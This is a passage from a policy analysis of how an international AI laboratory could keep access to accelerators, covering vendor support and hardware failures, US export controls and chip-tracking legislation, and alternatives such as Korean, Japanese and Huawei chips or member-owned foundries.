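An accelerator needs a driver, which lets the rest of the computer use it, and firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. If Nvidia stopped sending updates, the installed versions would keep working until the engineers needed a fix. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a firmware bug at Meta that stopped storage drives from accepting new data during a training run. Meta could detect and remove the faulty servers, but normally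 only a drive's manufacturer can correct its firmware.

Security patches are more urgent, because when a vendor fixes a flaw for its other customers, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and use it against anyone who couldn't install the patch. The laboratory could disconnect its cluster from the internet, but this would make work harder for researchers in other countries.

Hardware fails often in a large cluster. On a Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If all the chips stop for 10 minutes each time, only 44 percent of the time is spent training. Meta's new method restarts only the affected group of chips, which raises the share to 80 percent.

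Most of these interruptions don't mean a chip has permanently failed. Engineers can clear some with a restart, and a few faulty machines can cause many interruptions. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors.

According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, a cluster would have 78 percent of its hardware left after a year at the lower rate and 54 percent at the higher one. If the laboratory's own staff could fix half of the failures, it would have 89 or 74 percent left.

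Network parts last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba data showing that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. A cluster with 100,000 such links would lose 57 a month, so a laboratory could easily store enough spares to last for years.

The lab's staff can learn to swap a server or a cable, but may need the manufacturer's technicians to diagnose a fault in a liquid-cooled rack. Governments already see technicians as a means of control. The Match Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment for China, would originally have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the current version would instead require them to get American permission. The bill doesn't cover AI servers, but Congress could restrict servicing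 of those in the same way.

There is little public evidence on what happens when a large AI cluster loses its vendor's support, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| What the laboratory loses | When it would feel the loss |
|---|---|
| Security patches | Days to months, when someone finds the next serious flaw |
| Software licences | On the renewal date, if the product stops working without one |
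| Technicians | Weeks, at the first fault its own staff can't diagnose |
| Replacement parts | Weeks to months, when spares run out |
| Drivers and firmware | Months, or at the first serious bug |
| Next generation of chips | About a year, as competitors install it |

### Owned and rented machines under pressure

A cloud provider can lock out a customer in minutes by cancelling its logins. The provider also has to obey its home government, so an American company might have to end service at a data centre in Frankfurt even if both the company and Germany wanted it to continue. The International Criminal Court's trouble with American services after US sanctions has made European governments more aware of this risk.

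The US government may gain more power over the rental of computing hardware. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled hardware if it found a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. That wording is broad enough to cover a laboratory with no Chinese users.

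The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres changed Chinese tenants' plans within weeks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* relays reports that the developer Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million deal to lease capacity in Indonesia. Another developer, Zhipu AI, had not released a model planned for November, and the restrictions could delay it until 2027. The rule was aimed at these companies, so an allied laboratory shouldn't expect the same treatment.

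Chip distributors have reportedly gone further than the rule, telling customers that they won't sell to any company that rents any amount of computing power to Chinese businesses. Distributors could therefore refuse orders from a laboratory that includes China even if it kept its Chinese users below the legal threshold of about 758 H100s.

A laboratory that owns its machines is in a stronger position than one that rents them. If the US government forbade Nvidia to support a cluster in Germany, a laboratory that owned the cluster could still finish its training run and serve the model. It would lose updates, Nvidia's repairs and future chips, and it might need a licence to change how it used the machines. If the laboratory rented machines in a foreign-owned data centre, the host government could seize the data centre so that the laboratory could keep using them, but this would probably end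 support for the machines.

A tenant can at least protect its model by keeping a copy in another country. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes, and a full copy of an unfinished training run might be seven times as large. A line that carries 100 gigabits a second would send that copy in about 19 minutes. If the laboratory did this every day, it would lose at most a day's training in a lockout, but it would still have to find other machines, which could easily take a year in a shortage.

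### A cluster that stops growing

The performance of the world's leading AI clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If sales to the laboratory stopped when its cluster equaled the leader's, and it kept every machine running, then at that rate it would have 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, of the leader's performance after one year. After two years it would have 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16 percent.

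| Leader's yearly growth | Laboratory's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 42% | 17% | 7% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.7 times | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 4 times | 25% | 6% | 2% |

The study's 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 2.4 to 2.7. The last row uses the growth rate of OpenAI's total computing in 2024 and 2025, though that total covers many clusters.

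Failed hardware makes the decline a little worse. If the laboratory permanently lost 1 percent of its machines a month, its share at a growth rate of 2.5 would be 35 percent after one year and 13 percent after two.

A ban on only the newest chips would do less damage. Leading clusters grew about equally from more chips and better chips, each of which multiplied capacity by 1.6 a year. If the laboratory could still buy older chips and multiplied its stock by 1.6 each year, it would have 64 percent of the leader's capacity after one year and 41 percent after two. It would also need more electricity than the leader for the same work.

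The laboratory could fall behind even if nobody refused it anything. The leading public-sector clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for industry. If the laboratory started level with the leading company and grew at the public-sector rate, it would have 70 percent of the leader's capacity after one year and half after two.

Better algorithms would help, because they let a developer get the same result with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed halved every year, then after two years the frozen cluster could train a model that would have needed a cluster four times as large on the day sales stopped. The cluster's models would keep improving, which might be enough for safety research or for many public services.

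But if the leader uses the same algorithms, its models improve too, and after two years the laboratory still has only 16 percent of the leader's capacity. To make up the difference, the laboratory would need methods 6.25 times as efficient as the leader's.

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about this. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, whose models came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. But a leader can adopt any method its competitors publish, and can use its extra computing power to test more ideas. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, a laboratory with a frozen cluster might fall behind in algorithms as well as hardware.

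### Can a supplier find a chip or switch it off?

If a supplier could disable chips remotely, owning them would be little better than renting them. People often discuss remote disabling together with location tracking, but the technology for tracking is much more developed.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method of checking where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which contains a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets its reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up.

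Researchers have shown that location verification works on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank IAPS, judges that a software-only version would be feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an industry critic suggests that determined users could easily defeat such tracking. An Infineon executive says his company calculated that building it in would have raised the price of a $2 chip to $5, but a few extra dollars wouldn't matter for an AI accelerator.

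Nvidia has its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Before the software's release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that customers would install it themselves and that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it.

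According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. The announcement concerns neoclouds, so it would affect a laboratory that rents from a neocloud sooner than one that owns its machines.

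In early December 2026, no American law required tracking, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed has agreed to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

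Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

The Act would let officials find a chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. If those licences expired every month, the US government could stop a laboratory's cluster within a month by refusing to renew them, even though the laboratory owned the machines.

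Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses capping how many accelerators an owner can connect, if the risks justified it and regulations allowed. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests slowing the links between chips in restricted places. Either method could prevent a laboratory from training large models while still letting it run finished ones.

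The Chinese government has accused Nvidia of already having a way to shut down chips remotely. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied it. Reber wrote on the company's blog, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers could use them too.

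Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia can switch off chips it has sold. IAPS treats remote locking and throttling as possibilities that would require new mechanisms in future chips. Still, a buyer can't easily rule out a hidden function in a chip with billions of transistors. Nvidia also controls the firmware, because its GPUs accept only versions that carry its digital signature. In principle, it could write an update that limits a chip. The owner could refuse the update, but would then miss the fixes in it.

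### How tracking could help a laboratory buy chips

The same features could make a supplier or government more willing to sell. According to the original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. An owner could also use location reports as good evidence that no chips had gone to a restricted buyer, which would help with an official whose main worry was that they might end up in China.

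The November rule is about who uses a chip, which location reports don't reveal. To reassure Washington about users, the laboratory would have to share customer records or accept metering, which measures how much computing each user uses. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* proposes metering that detects violations without revealing sensitive data. But metering wouldn't satisfy an official who didn't want another laboratory at the frontier.

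Tracking would also complicate security, because tracked chips have to respond to outside servers, and a laboratory worried about theft of its models might prefer to isolate the cluster. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version of the bill that would also count periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the laboratory would have to persuade it to accept audits. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for predictable inspections, but an international laboratory could admit inspectors at short notice.

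That version would also require reports to BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. If 2 percent of a laboratory's 400,000 GPUs failed in a month, 8,000 chips would stop responding. The laboratory would need an accurate inventory to show that they were broken and hadn't been diverted.

A laboratory could reasonably agree to tracking but refuse any mechanism that lets one supplier or government disable its chips. Under some proposals, members would instead share control of a kill switch. Before signing, the laboratory should have independent engineers examine the tracking software and get Nvidia's written promise not to add shutdown functions in later updates.

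### Spare parts, escrow, contracts and treaties

Spare parts are the simplest protection. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an American supercomputer, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs to handle failures. For a laboratory with 400,000 GPUs, that means 20,000 to 80,000 extra. At Leicht's estimated price per GPU, they would cost roughly $2 billion to $8 billion, though his figure includes the cost of buildings that stored spares wouldn't need.

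Better maintenance can replace much of this stock. Cui calculates that raising GPU availability to 99.9 percent would cut the number of extra GPUs needed by a factor of four. The laboratory should also store plenty of cables, drives and power supplies, which are cheap compared with GPUs. With enough spares it could keep the cluster running for years, but the cluster would still become obsolete.

Under a software escrow agreement, a third party holds a vendor's source code and releases it if the vendor stops providing support. These agreements are common for business software but would be harder to arrange for accelerators, because Nvidia would be reluctant to hand over some of its most valuable code. The laboratory would also need Nvidia's signing key to install modified firmware, and anyone with that key could write firmware for other customers' chips. Releasing unpublished American code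 to a foreign laboratory might also require an export licence, which the US government would probably be least willing to grant when the laboratory needed the code.

To help with many ordinary problems, the laboratory could keep a copy of every driver, firmware file and manual it received, along with the tools to reinstall them. It could also negotiate licences that never expire and don't need to contact the vendor's servers. If a vendor later withdrew support, software that already worked wouldn't stop, though the laboratory would have to find its own fixes for new flaws.

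A service contract under neutral law, such as Swiss law, would help against a supplier that raised prices or neglected repairs for commercial reasons. It could require a stock of parts at the site and training for the laboratory's own technicians. It would do much less against an export ban, because such contracts usually excuse a supplier from obligations it can't legally meet. Even if the laboratory won in arbitration, it would probably receive money rather than working machines.

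Using several hosts limits the damage that any one host or government can do. If the laboratory rents equal shares from four unrelated companies, losing one removes a quarter of its capacity. But if all four are American, or all four need Nvidia's support, the US government could still affect every site. Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", which includes writing portability into standards and purchasing contracts. Portability would mean that the laboratory could move its work to another provider or another make of chip. The laboratory should test this regularly, because software that runs well on one make may be slow on another.

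A treaty could forbid members from interrupting supplies, support or electricity, and could require them to give notice before leaving. It would bind only its members, so a laboratory without the United States would get no promise from the government with the most power over its hardware. In a US-led laboratory, the United States could accept these terms, but under American law Congress can override a treaty with a later statute.

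The effect of a notice period depends on what it guarantees. If the treaty guaranteed two more years of patches and repairs but no new chips, the laboratory would end the period with a working cluster and 16 percent of the leader's capacity. If it also guaranteed enough new chips to grow at the leader's rate, the laboratory would still match the leader when the period ended, and would have had two years to find another supplier.

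## Could it do without American chips?

With two years' notice, a laboratory could probably move its work from Nvidia's chips to Google's or AMD's. It could not build a foundry in that time, and it probably couldn't finish a chip of its own. How long it needs depends on how much independence it wants, and on whether it worries most about being refused chips, getting them late, losing access to them later, or being left with outdated ones.

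### Four degrees of independence

| Source of chips | Refusal | Delay | Withdrawal | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another American supplier | No help | Helps if the hold-up is at Nvidia | Limits the loss to one vendor's machines | Helps if only Nvidia stops selling |
| Non-American design made at TSMC | Little help | No help | Mostly removed | Helps only if the designer keeps up |
| Non-American design made at a member's foundry | Removes Taiwan's veto but not Washington's | Removes the wait at TSMC | Mostly removed | Helps only if designer and foundry both keep up |
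| Chinese chips | Replaces Washington's veto with Beijing's | Worse | Makes Huawei the vendor instead of Nvidia | Worse |

Switching to another American supplier is technically realistic. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a frontier model doesn't need Nvidia's chips. But the US government can stop all of these companies from selling to the laboratory.

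A non-American design mainly protects against withdrawal. If the designer is in a member state, the members can make sure the laboratory has the source code, the manuals and the key for signing new firmware.

Owning a foundry would protect a member much less against an American refusal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US government kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it rewrote the other controls in November. TSMC, Samsung and Japan's new foundry Rapidus all use American machines. A member with its own foundry would therefore still need American permission for some of the chips it made, unless it replaced all the American machines and software. No foundry outside China seems to be trying to do that.

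### European, Japanese and South Korean chips

Nobody is known to have trained a frontier-scale model on a European, Japanese or South Korean chip. The table compares the most relevant of these chips with Huawei's.

| Chip | Foundry | Memory | Largest known training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhea1 (SiPearl, France) | TSMC | HBM2E | None |
| A64FX (Fujitsu, Japan) | TSMC | HBM2 | About 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
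| RNGD (FuriosaAI, South Korea) | TSMC | HBM3 from SK Hynix | None |
| Rebel-Quad (Rebellions, South Korea) | Samsung | HBM3E | None |
| Ascend (Huawei, China) | SMIC, with older parts from TSMC | Stockpiled South Korean HBM, now also Huawei's own | About 10^25 FLOP |

Europe's best-known project, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor that would work alongside accelerators in a supercomputer. It was developed under the EU-funded European Processor Initiative, which began in December 2018. SiPearl sent the final design to TSMC in July 2025, years later than planned. A newer EU programme, DARE, started in March 2025 with €240 million and includes an AI chip from the Dutch company Axelera, but only for inference.

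Japan has trained a language model on its own processors. In 2024 a group of universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 380 billion tokens (fragments of text) using 13,824 computing nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/34,000 of the example run of 10^27. Japan seems to have concluded that its own processors weren't enough on their own, because it chose Nvidia GPUs for Fugaku's successor.

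The South Korean chips are closer to what a laboratory could use, though they too are for inference. LG's AI research arm ran its own 32-billion-parameter model on FuriosaAI's RNGD and reported 2.25 times the performance per watt of the GPUs it used for comparison. A customer's test is better evidence than a data sheet, but this one covers a single, fairly small model. FuriosaAI's first production batch, in early 2026, was about 4,000 cards, which together have roughly the peak 8-bit performance of 1,000 H100s.

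Rebellions claims that its Rebel-Quad has about the same peak 8-bit performance as an H100. Samsung makes it, so South Korea could supply the design, the foundry and the memory itself. No other likely member could do that today. Rebellions would still have to show that the chip can train a large model, which takes fast links between thousands of chips and software that can keep them all busy for months.

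Software is a problem for every newcomer. Researchers usually write their programs in PyTorch, which passes the calculations to code that the chip's maker provides. Nvidia has been improving its code for almost twenty years, and most new methods run on it first. A newcomer's chip may run an established model well but run an unusual experiment slowly, or not at all. This matters less for a finished model, since engineers can optimise one program and run it millions of times.

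Inference could therefore be a good place to start using non-American chips. On the earlier estimate, serving the model takes half of a laboratory's computing. If non-American chips eventually handled that half, an American refusal to supply chips would stop new training, but the members' hospitals and ministries could keep using the models they had.

### Who may design an advanced chip?

The laboratory could also design its own accelerator and order it from TSMC or Samsung. Under American rules, it would then need a particular legal status as a designer.

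This requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS had found that Chinese buyers were using shell companies and intermediaries to get chips, and that a customer could misstate a chip's performance. Foundries can't easily catch a misstatement, because their contracts may forbid them to analyse the design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance.

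BIS therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or anything finer, is a restricted data-centre chip. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes three ways a chip could originally be exempted. The designer could have trusted status with BIS, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or one of 24 approved packagers could confirm that the finished chip was below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion. Small design firms without trusted status mostly relied on the last two.

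A frontier accelerator would have too many transistors to qualify under the transistor limit. An H100 has 80 billion, and any chip that could replace it would be far over the limit. The laboratory would instead need to be an "approved" or "authorized" designer.

Approved designers are companies that a committee of US agencies has vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon. Only seven were from outside the United States: Infineon, NXP, Nokia, Sony, Mitsubishi, MediaTek and Realtek. SiPearl, Fujitsu, FuriosaAI and Rebellions were not on it.

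Authorized designer status is temporary. A designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two American lists that cover most close allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in an arms-embargoed country. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

The November 2026 rule made this status much more important. According to the National Law Review, foundries and packagers now need a licence for restricted chips from a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going. The rule also removed the transistor-count routes for designers in China, Singapore, Brazil and other countries. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers cannot be authorized, and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS hasn't already approved.

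### A test with the laboratory's own chip

Suppose the laboratory has its headquarters in Geneva and starts designing an accelerator in January 2027. Switzerland is in one of the allied groups, so the laboratory can become authorized. BIS originally let eligible designers keep this status without applying for approval until April 2026, and a later notice in the Federal Register moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer has to apply for approval and counts as authorized for only 180 days.

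Unless BIS changes the timetable again, the date of the application matters a lot. If the laboratory applied when it began designing, its authorization would run out in the middle of 2027, years before the foundry had anything to ship. If it applied just before the first shipment, perhaps in 2029, it would have about six months of cover, enough for one or two batches. If BIS didn't approve the laboratory within that time, the foundry would need licences for later shipments.

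Before approving an applicant, the committee considers its record of complying with export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent misuse of computing power. The laboratory would have no record because it would be new, and it would have many relationships to review if dozens of states joined. If the committee rejects its application, the laboratory can still ask for licences or apply again.

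A laboratory in Singapore or Brazil couldn't be authorized, so it would need approval or a licence before the foundry shipped its first chip. A laboratory with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China couldn't be approved either, so OpenSeek, the proposed joint laboratory of the United States and China, would have to settle its legal seat before designing chips.

Using a member's foundry wouldn't avoid the requirement. The controls cover transfers within a country as well as exports, so if Rapidus made the chip in Hokkaido with American machines, it could need a licence to deliver the chip to the laboratory's site in Osaka. A government might tell its foundry to ignore the requirement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control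 system.

The easiest solution may be to hire a designer that BIS already approves. Broadcom and MediaTek help Google design its TPUs. NXP and Infineon have their headquarters in likely member states, but neither has designed a frontier accelerator. It isn't clear whether BIS would treat the contractor or the laboratory as the designer. The laboratory should ask BIS before it signs the contract, because whether it gets any chips could depend on the answer.

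Foundries are already being cautious. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including deliveries of phone chips, while they applied for licences. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that TSMC also held shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied. TSMC hasn't confirmed the Nikkei report. Morales (2026) notes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that foundries can no longer rely on the specifications customers give them. So a laboratory with an unusual legal form should expect questions and delays even if it is eligible.

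### What a separate supply chain would cost

Designing a chip is cheap compared with manufacturing it. Industry estimates put the design cost for the most advanced processes at roughly $500 million to $700 million. Spread over the 400,000 chips in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the higher figure would add $1,750 per chip, while an Nvidia GPU costs more than $110,000 with the systems around it. The laboratory would also have to pay for a large software team and for a new design with each generation, but a group of rich states could afford this.

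Developing a working chip for a leading manufacturing process takes about two to three years, and reaching volume production takes perhaps another year. If the laboratory began in 2027 and had TSMC or Samsung make the chips, it could have large numbers of its own around 2030. SiPearl's experience suggests that a first attempt could take much longer.

Rapidus shows roughly how much time and money a foundry adds. Eight Japanese companies founded it in August 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. Construction in Hokkaido began in September 2023, the pilot line started in April 2025, and Rapidus showed its first working transistors that July. It plans to begin mass production in the fiscal year that ends in March 2028, more than five years after its founding. It has estimated that reaching mass production will cost about 5 trillion yen (over $30 billion), and the Japanese government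 is paying a large part of that.

Rapidus's plan was unusually fast and had strong government support, but the company has not yet started mass production. Working transistors don't prove that a foundry can make large processors with few defects, something Intel and Samsung have both struggled to do. If other states founded a similar company in early 2027 and it kept to Rapidus's schedule, it would start mass production in 2032.

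The laboratory would also be a small customer. A standard wafer has room for about 60 of the largest processors. If half of them work and each accelerator needs two, one wafer supplies 15 accelerators, so 400,000 accelerators need about 27,000 wafers. Rapidus reportedly plans to start at around 6,000 wafers a month and, a year later, reach about 25,000 a month. At the higher rate, it would finish the laboratory's order in about five weeks.

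A foundry for the laboratory alone makes no economic sense. Spreading its $30 billion cost over the laboratory's 400,000 chips would add $75,000 to the cost of each. The laboratory's order would fill only five weeks of the year, so the foundry would have to fill the other 47 with phone processors, car chips and rival companies' accelerators, and persuade those customers to leave TSMC. Members might still want to build one to benefit their wider economies, and the laboratory could then promise to be an early customer.

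European plans don't include a European-owned advanced foundry this decade. The European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company in Dresden, of which TSMC owns 70 percent, is costing more than €10 billion, half of it German state aid. TSMC and its partners announced it in August 2023 and intend to begin production by the end of 2027. Its finest process will be in the 16/12-nanometre class, which TSMC used for Nvidia's V100 in 2017. A V100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about an eighth of an H100's, so the example run would take around 2.3 million V100s.

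Intel announced a more advanced plant for Magdeburg in 2022 and later put its cost at €30 billion. Germany offered almost €10 billion in aid, but Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Europe does have an advanced factory in Leixlip, Ireland, where Intel uses EUV machines, but Intel is an American company and decides what the factory makes.

Even with a foundry, the members would depend on others for memory and possibly for packaging. If South Korea joined, it would bring memory makers and Samsung's existing foundry, which would save the other members five years and most of the $30 billion.

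### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend is the only chip line outside the United States with large volumes and a record of training large models, but using it would also get a laboratory into more trouble than using any other source.

In 2025 Huawei's researchers published an account of training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. They used 13.2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the GPT-4 run. For a larger model, they reported utilisation of 30 percent on about 6,000 chips. Huawei made these measurements itself, but it describes finished runs in some technical detail.

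Independent Chinese developers have had less success. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia for training. A year later, according to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers were still training on Nvidia's chips and using Chinese ones mostly for inference. They have strong political and practical reasons to switch, so their continued use of Nvidia's chips for training is probably better evidence than Huawei's papers.

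The next chips should be better, but the gap remains large. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the peak rates that Huawei has announced:

| Chip | Planned for | Announced 8-bit peak (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 |

An H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, peaks at 1,979 on the same measure. A B200, which has shipped in volume since early 2025, peaks at 4,500. If Huawei keeps its promises, it will match the H100 about four and a half years after that chip's release and pass the B200 in 2029.

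Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its "super-nodes" link hundreds of Ascends so tightly that they work almost like one machine. Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes with the older Ascend 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At the standard 384 chips each, that would be over 384,000 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one such system had 1.7 times the peak computing performance of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but used about four times the electricity. That would raise running costs for a laboratory in Europe, where electricity is expensive.

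Buying enough chips would be difficult too. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it can't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. The 950DT has about half the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so DeepSeek's chips would need about a year for the example run at 40 percent utilisation, or 16 months at the 30 percent that Huawei reported.

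Memory is the other limit. When the research firm TechInsights took Ascend 910C chips apart in 2025, it found processor parts from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, apparently from old stocks. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, often at several times the normal price. Huawei says the 950 series uses its own memory, but hasn't disclosed who makes it or where. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start producing HBM3 in 2026, after its South Korean competitors had moved on to later generations.

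These shortages have made Ascend chips expensive. Ámbito puts the new list price of a 950DT above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, after a rise of 20 to 50 percent in under two months. Two of them together match an H100's 8-bit peak and would cost nearly $75,000. Leicht's estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips works out to about $40,000 per H100 equivalent, including the building. The older 910C costs only about $16,400, but it contained stockpiled foreign parts, so a laboratory couldn't count on a steady supply.

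### What a laboratory would risk by using them

In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could violate American export law. It reasoned that the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology and without a licence, and the law forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know about such a violation. BIS first said the warning applied to use "anywhere in the world", then softened the wording. The guidance doesn't name the 950 series, but the same reasoning could cover it.

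If BIS enforced this against a laboratory, it could fine the laboratory or put it on the Entity List, which would restrict sales to it by Nvidia, the cloud companies and any foundry making its own chips. A laboratory that bought Ascends as a backup could therefore lose its supply of Nvidia chips. US officials might tolerate a few test machines, but they could change their minds.

American procurement law adds a smaller risk. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) proposes rules to carry out a ban, starting in December 2027, on federal purchases of electronic products that contain certain Chinese chips. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) names the makers as SMIC, CXMT and the memory company YMTC. The ban wouldn't stop a European laboratory from buying Ascends. But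 server makers that sell to the American government have a reason to keep such chips out of their products, and a US-led laboratory that bought its machines through a federal agency couldn't get them.

If the laboratory included China, China could contribute Ascend machines on its own territory, and its researchers could use them for separate experiments or to serve the finished models. This would avoid exporting American chips to China. The other members would still have to ask whether their own staff could lawfully use the Chinese machines, and whether they trusted Beijing to keep the machines running.

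### Which route by when?

Until about 2029, a laboratory that wants to train frontier models has to use American chips. It can depend less on any one company by running its software on two makes of chip from the start, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. If its cluster started level with the leading one and it bought no more chips during a five-year wait for a foundry to open, it would end up with about 1 percent of the leading cluster's performance.

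South Korean inference chips are worth buying in small numbers now, mostly so that engineers can find out what works. If the tests go well, the laboratory could place a large order and move some of its serving to these chips in 2028 or 2029, when the manufacturers will have had time to expand.

For the early 2030s, the best investment looks like a chip that the laboratory designs itself and has made at Samsung or TSMC. It costs less than 2 percent of a single large GPU order and gives the members control over updates and repairs. They would have to start in 2027 or 2028, and an inference chip would be a safer first project than a training chip. The US government could still block it, so the members would still need good relations with the United States.

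A member-owned foundry could help from about 2032, or a few years earlier if Rapidus meets its targets and Japan is a member. Doing entirely without American permission would take longer, because someone would first have to replace the American machines inside the foundry. China has been trying to do this since at least 2019, with far more money and engineers than any laboratory would have, and Huawei still can't make enough chips for its own customers.

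## Would its members' own suppliers give it bargaining power?

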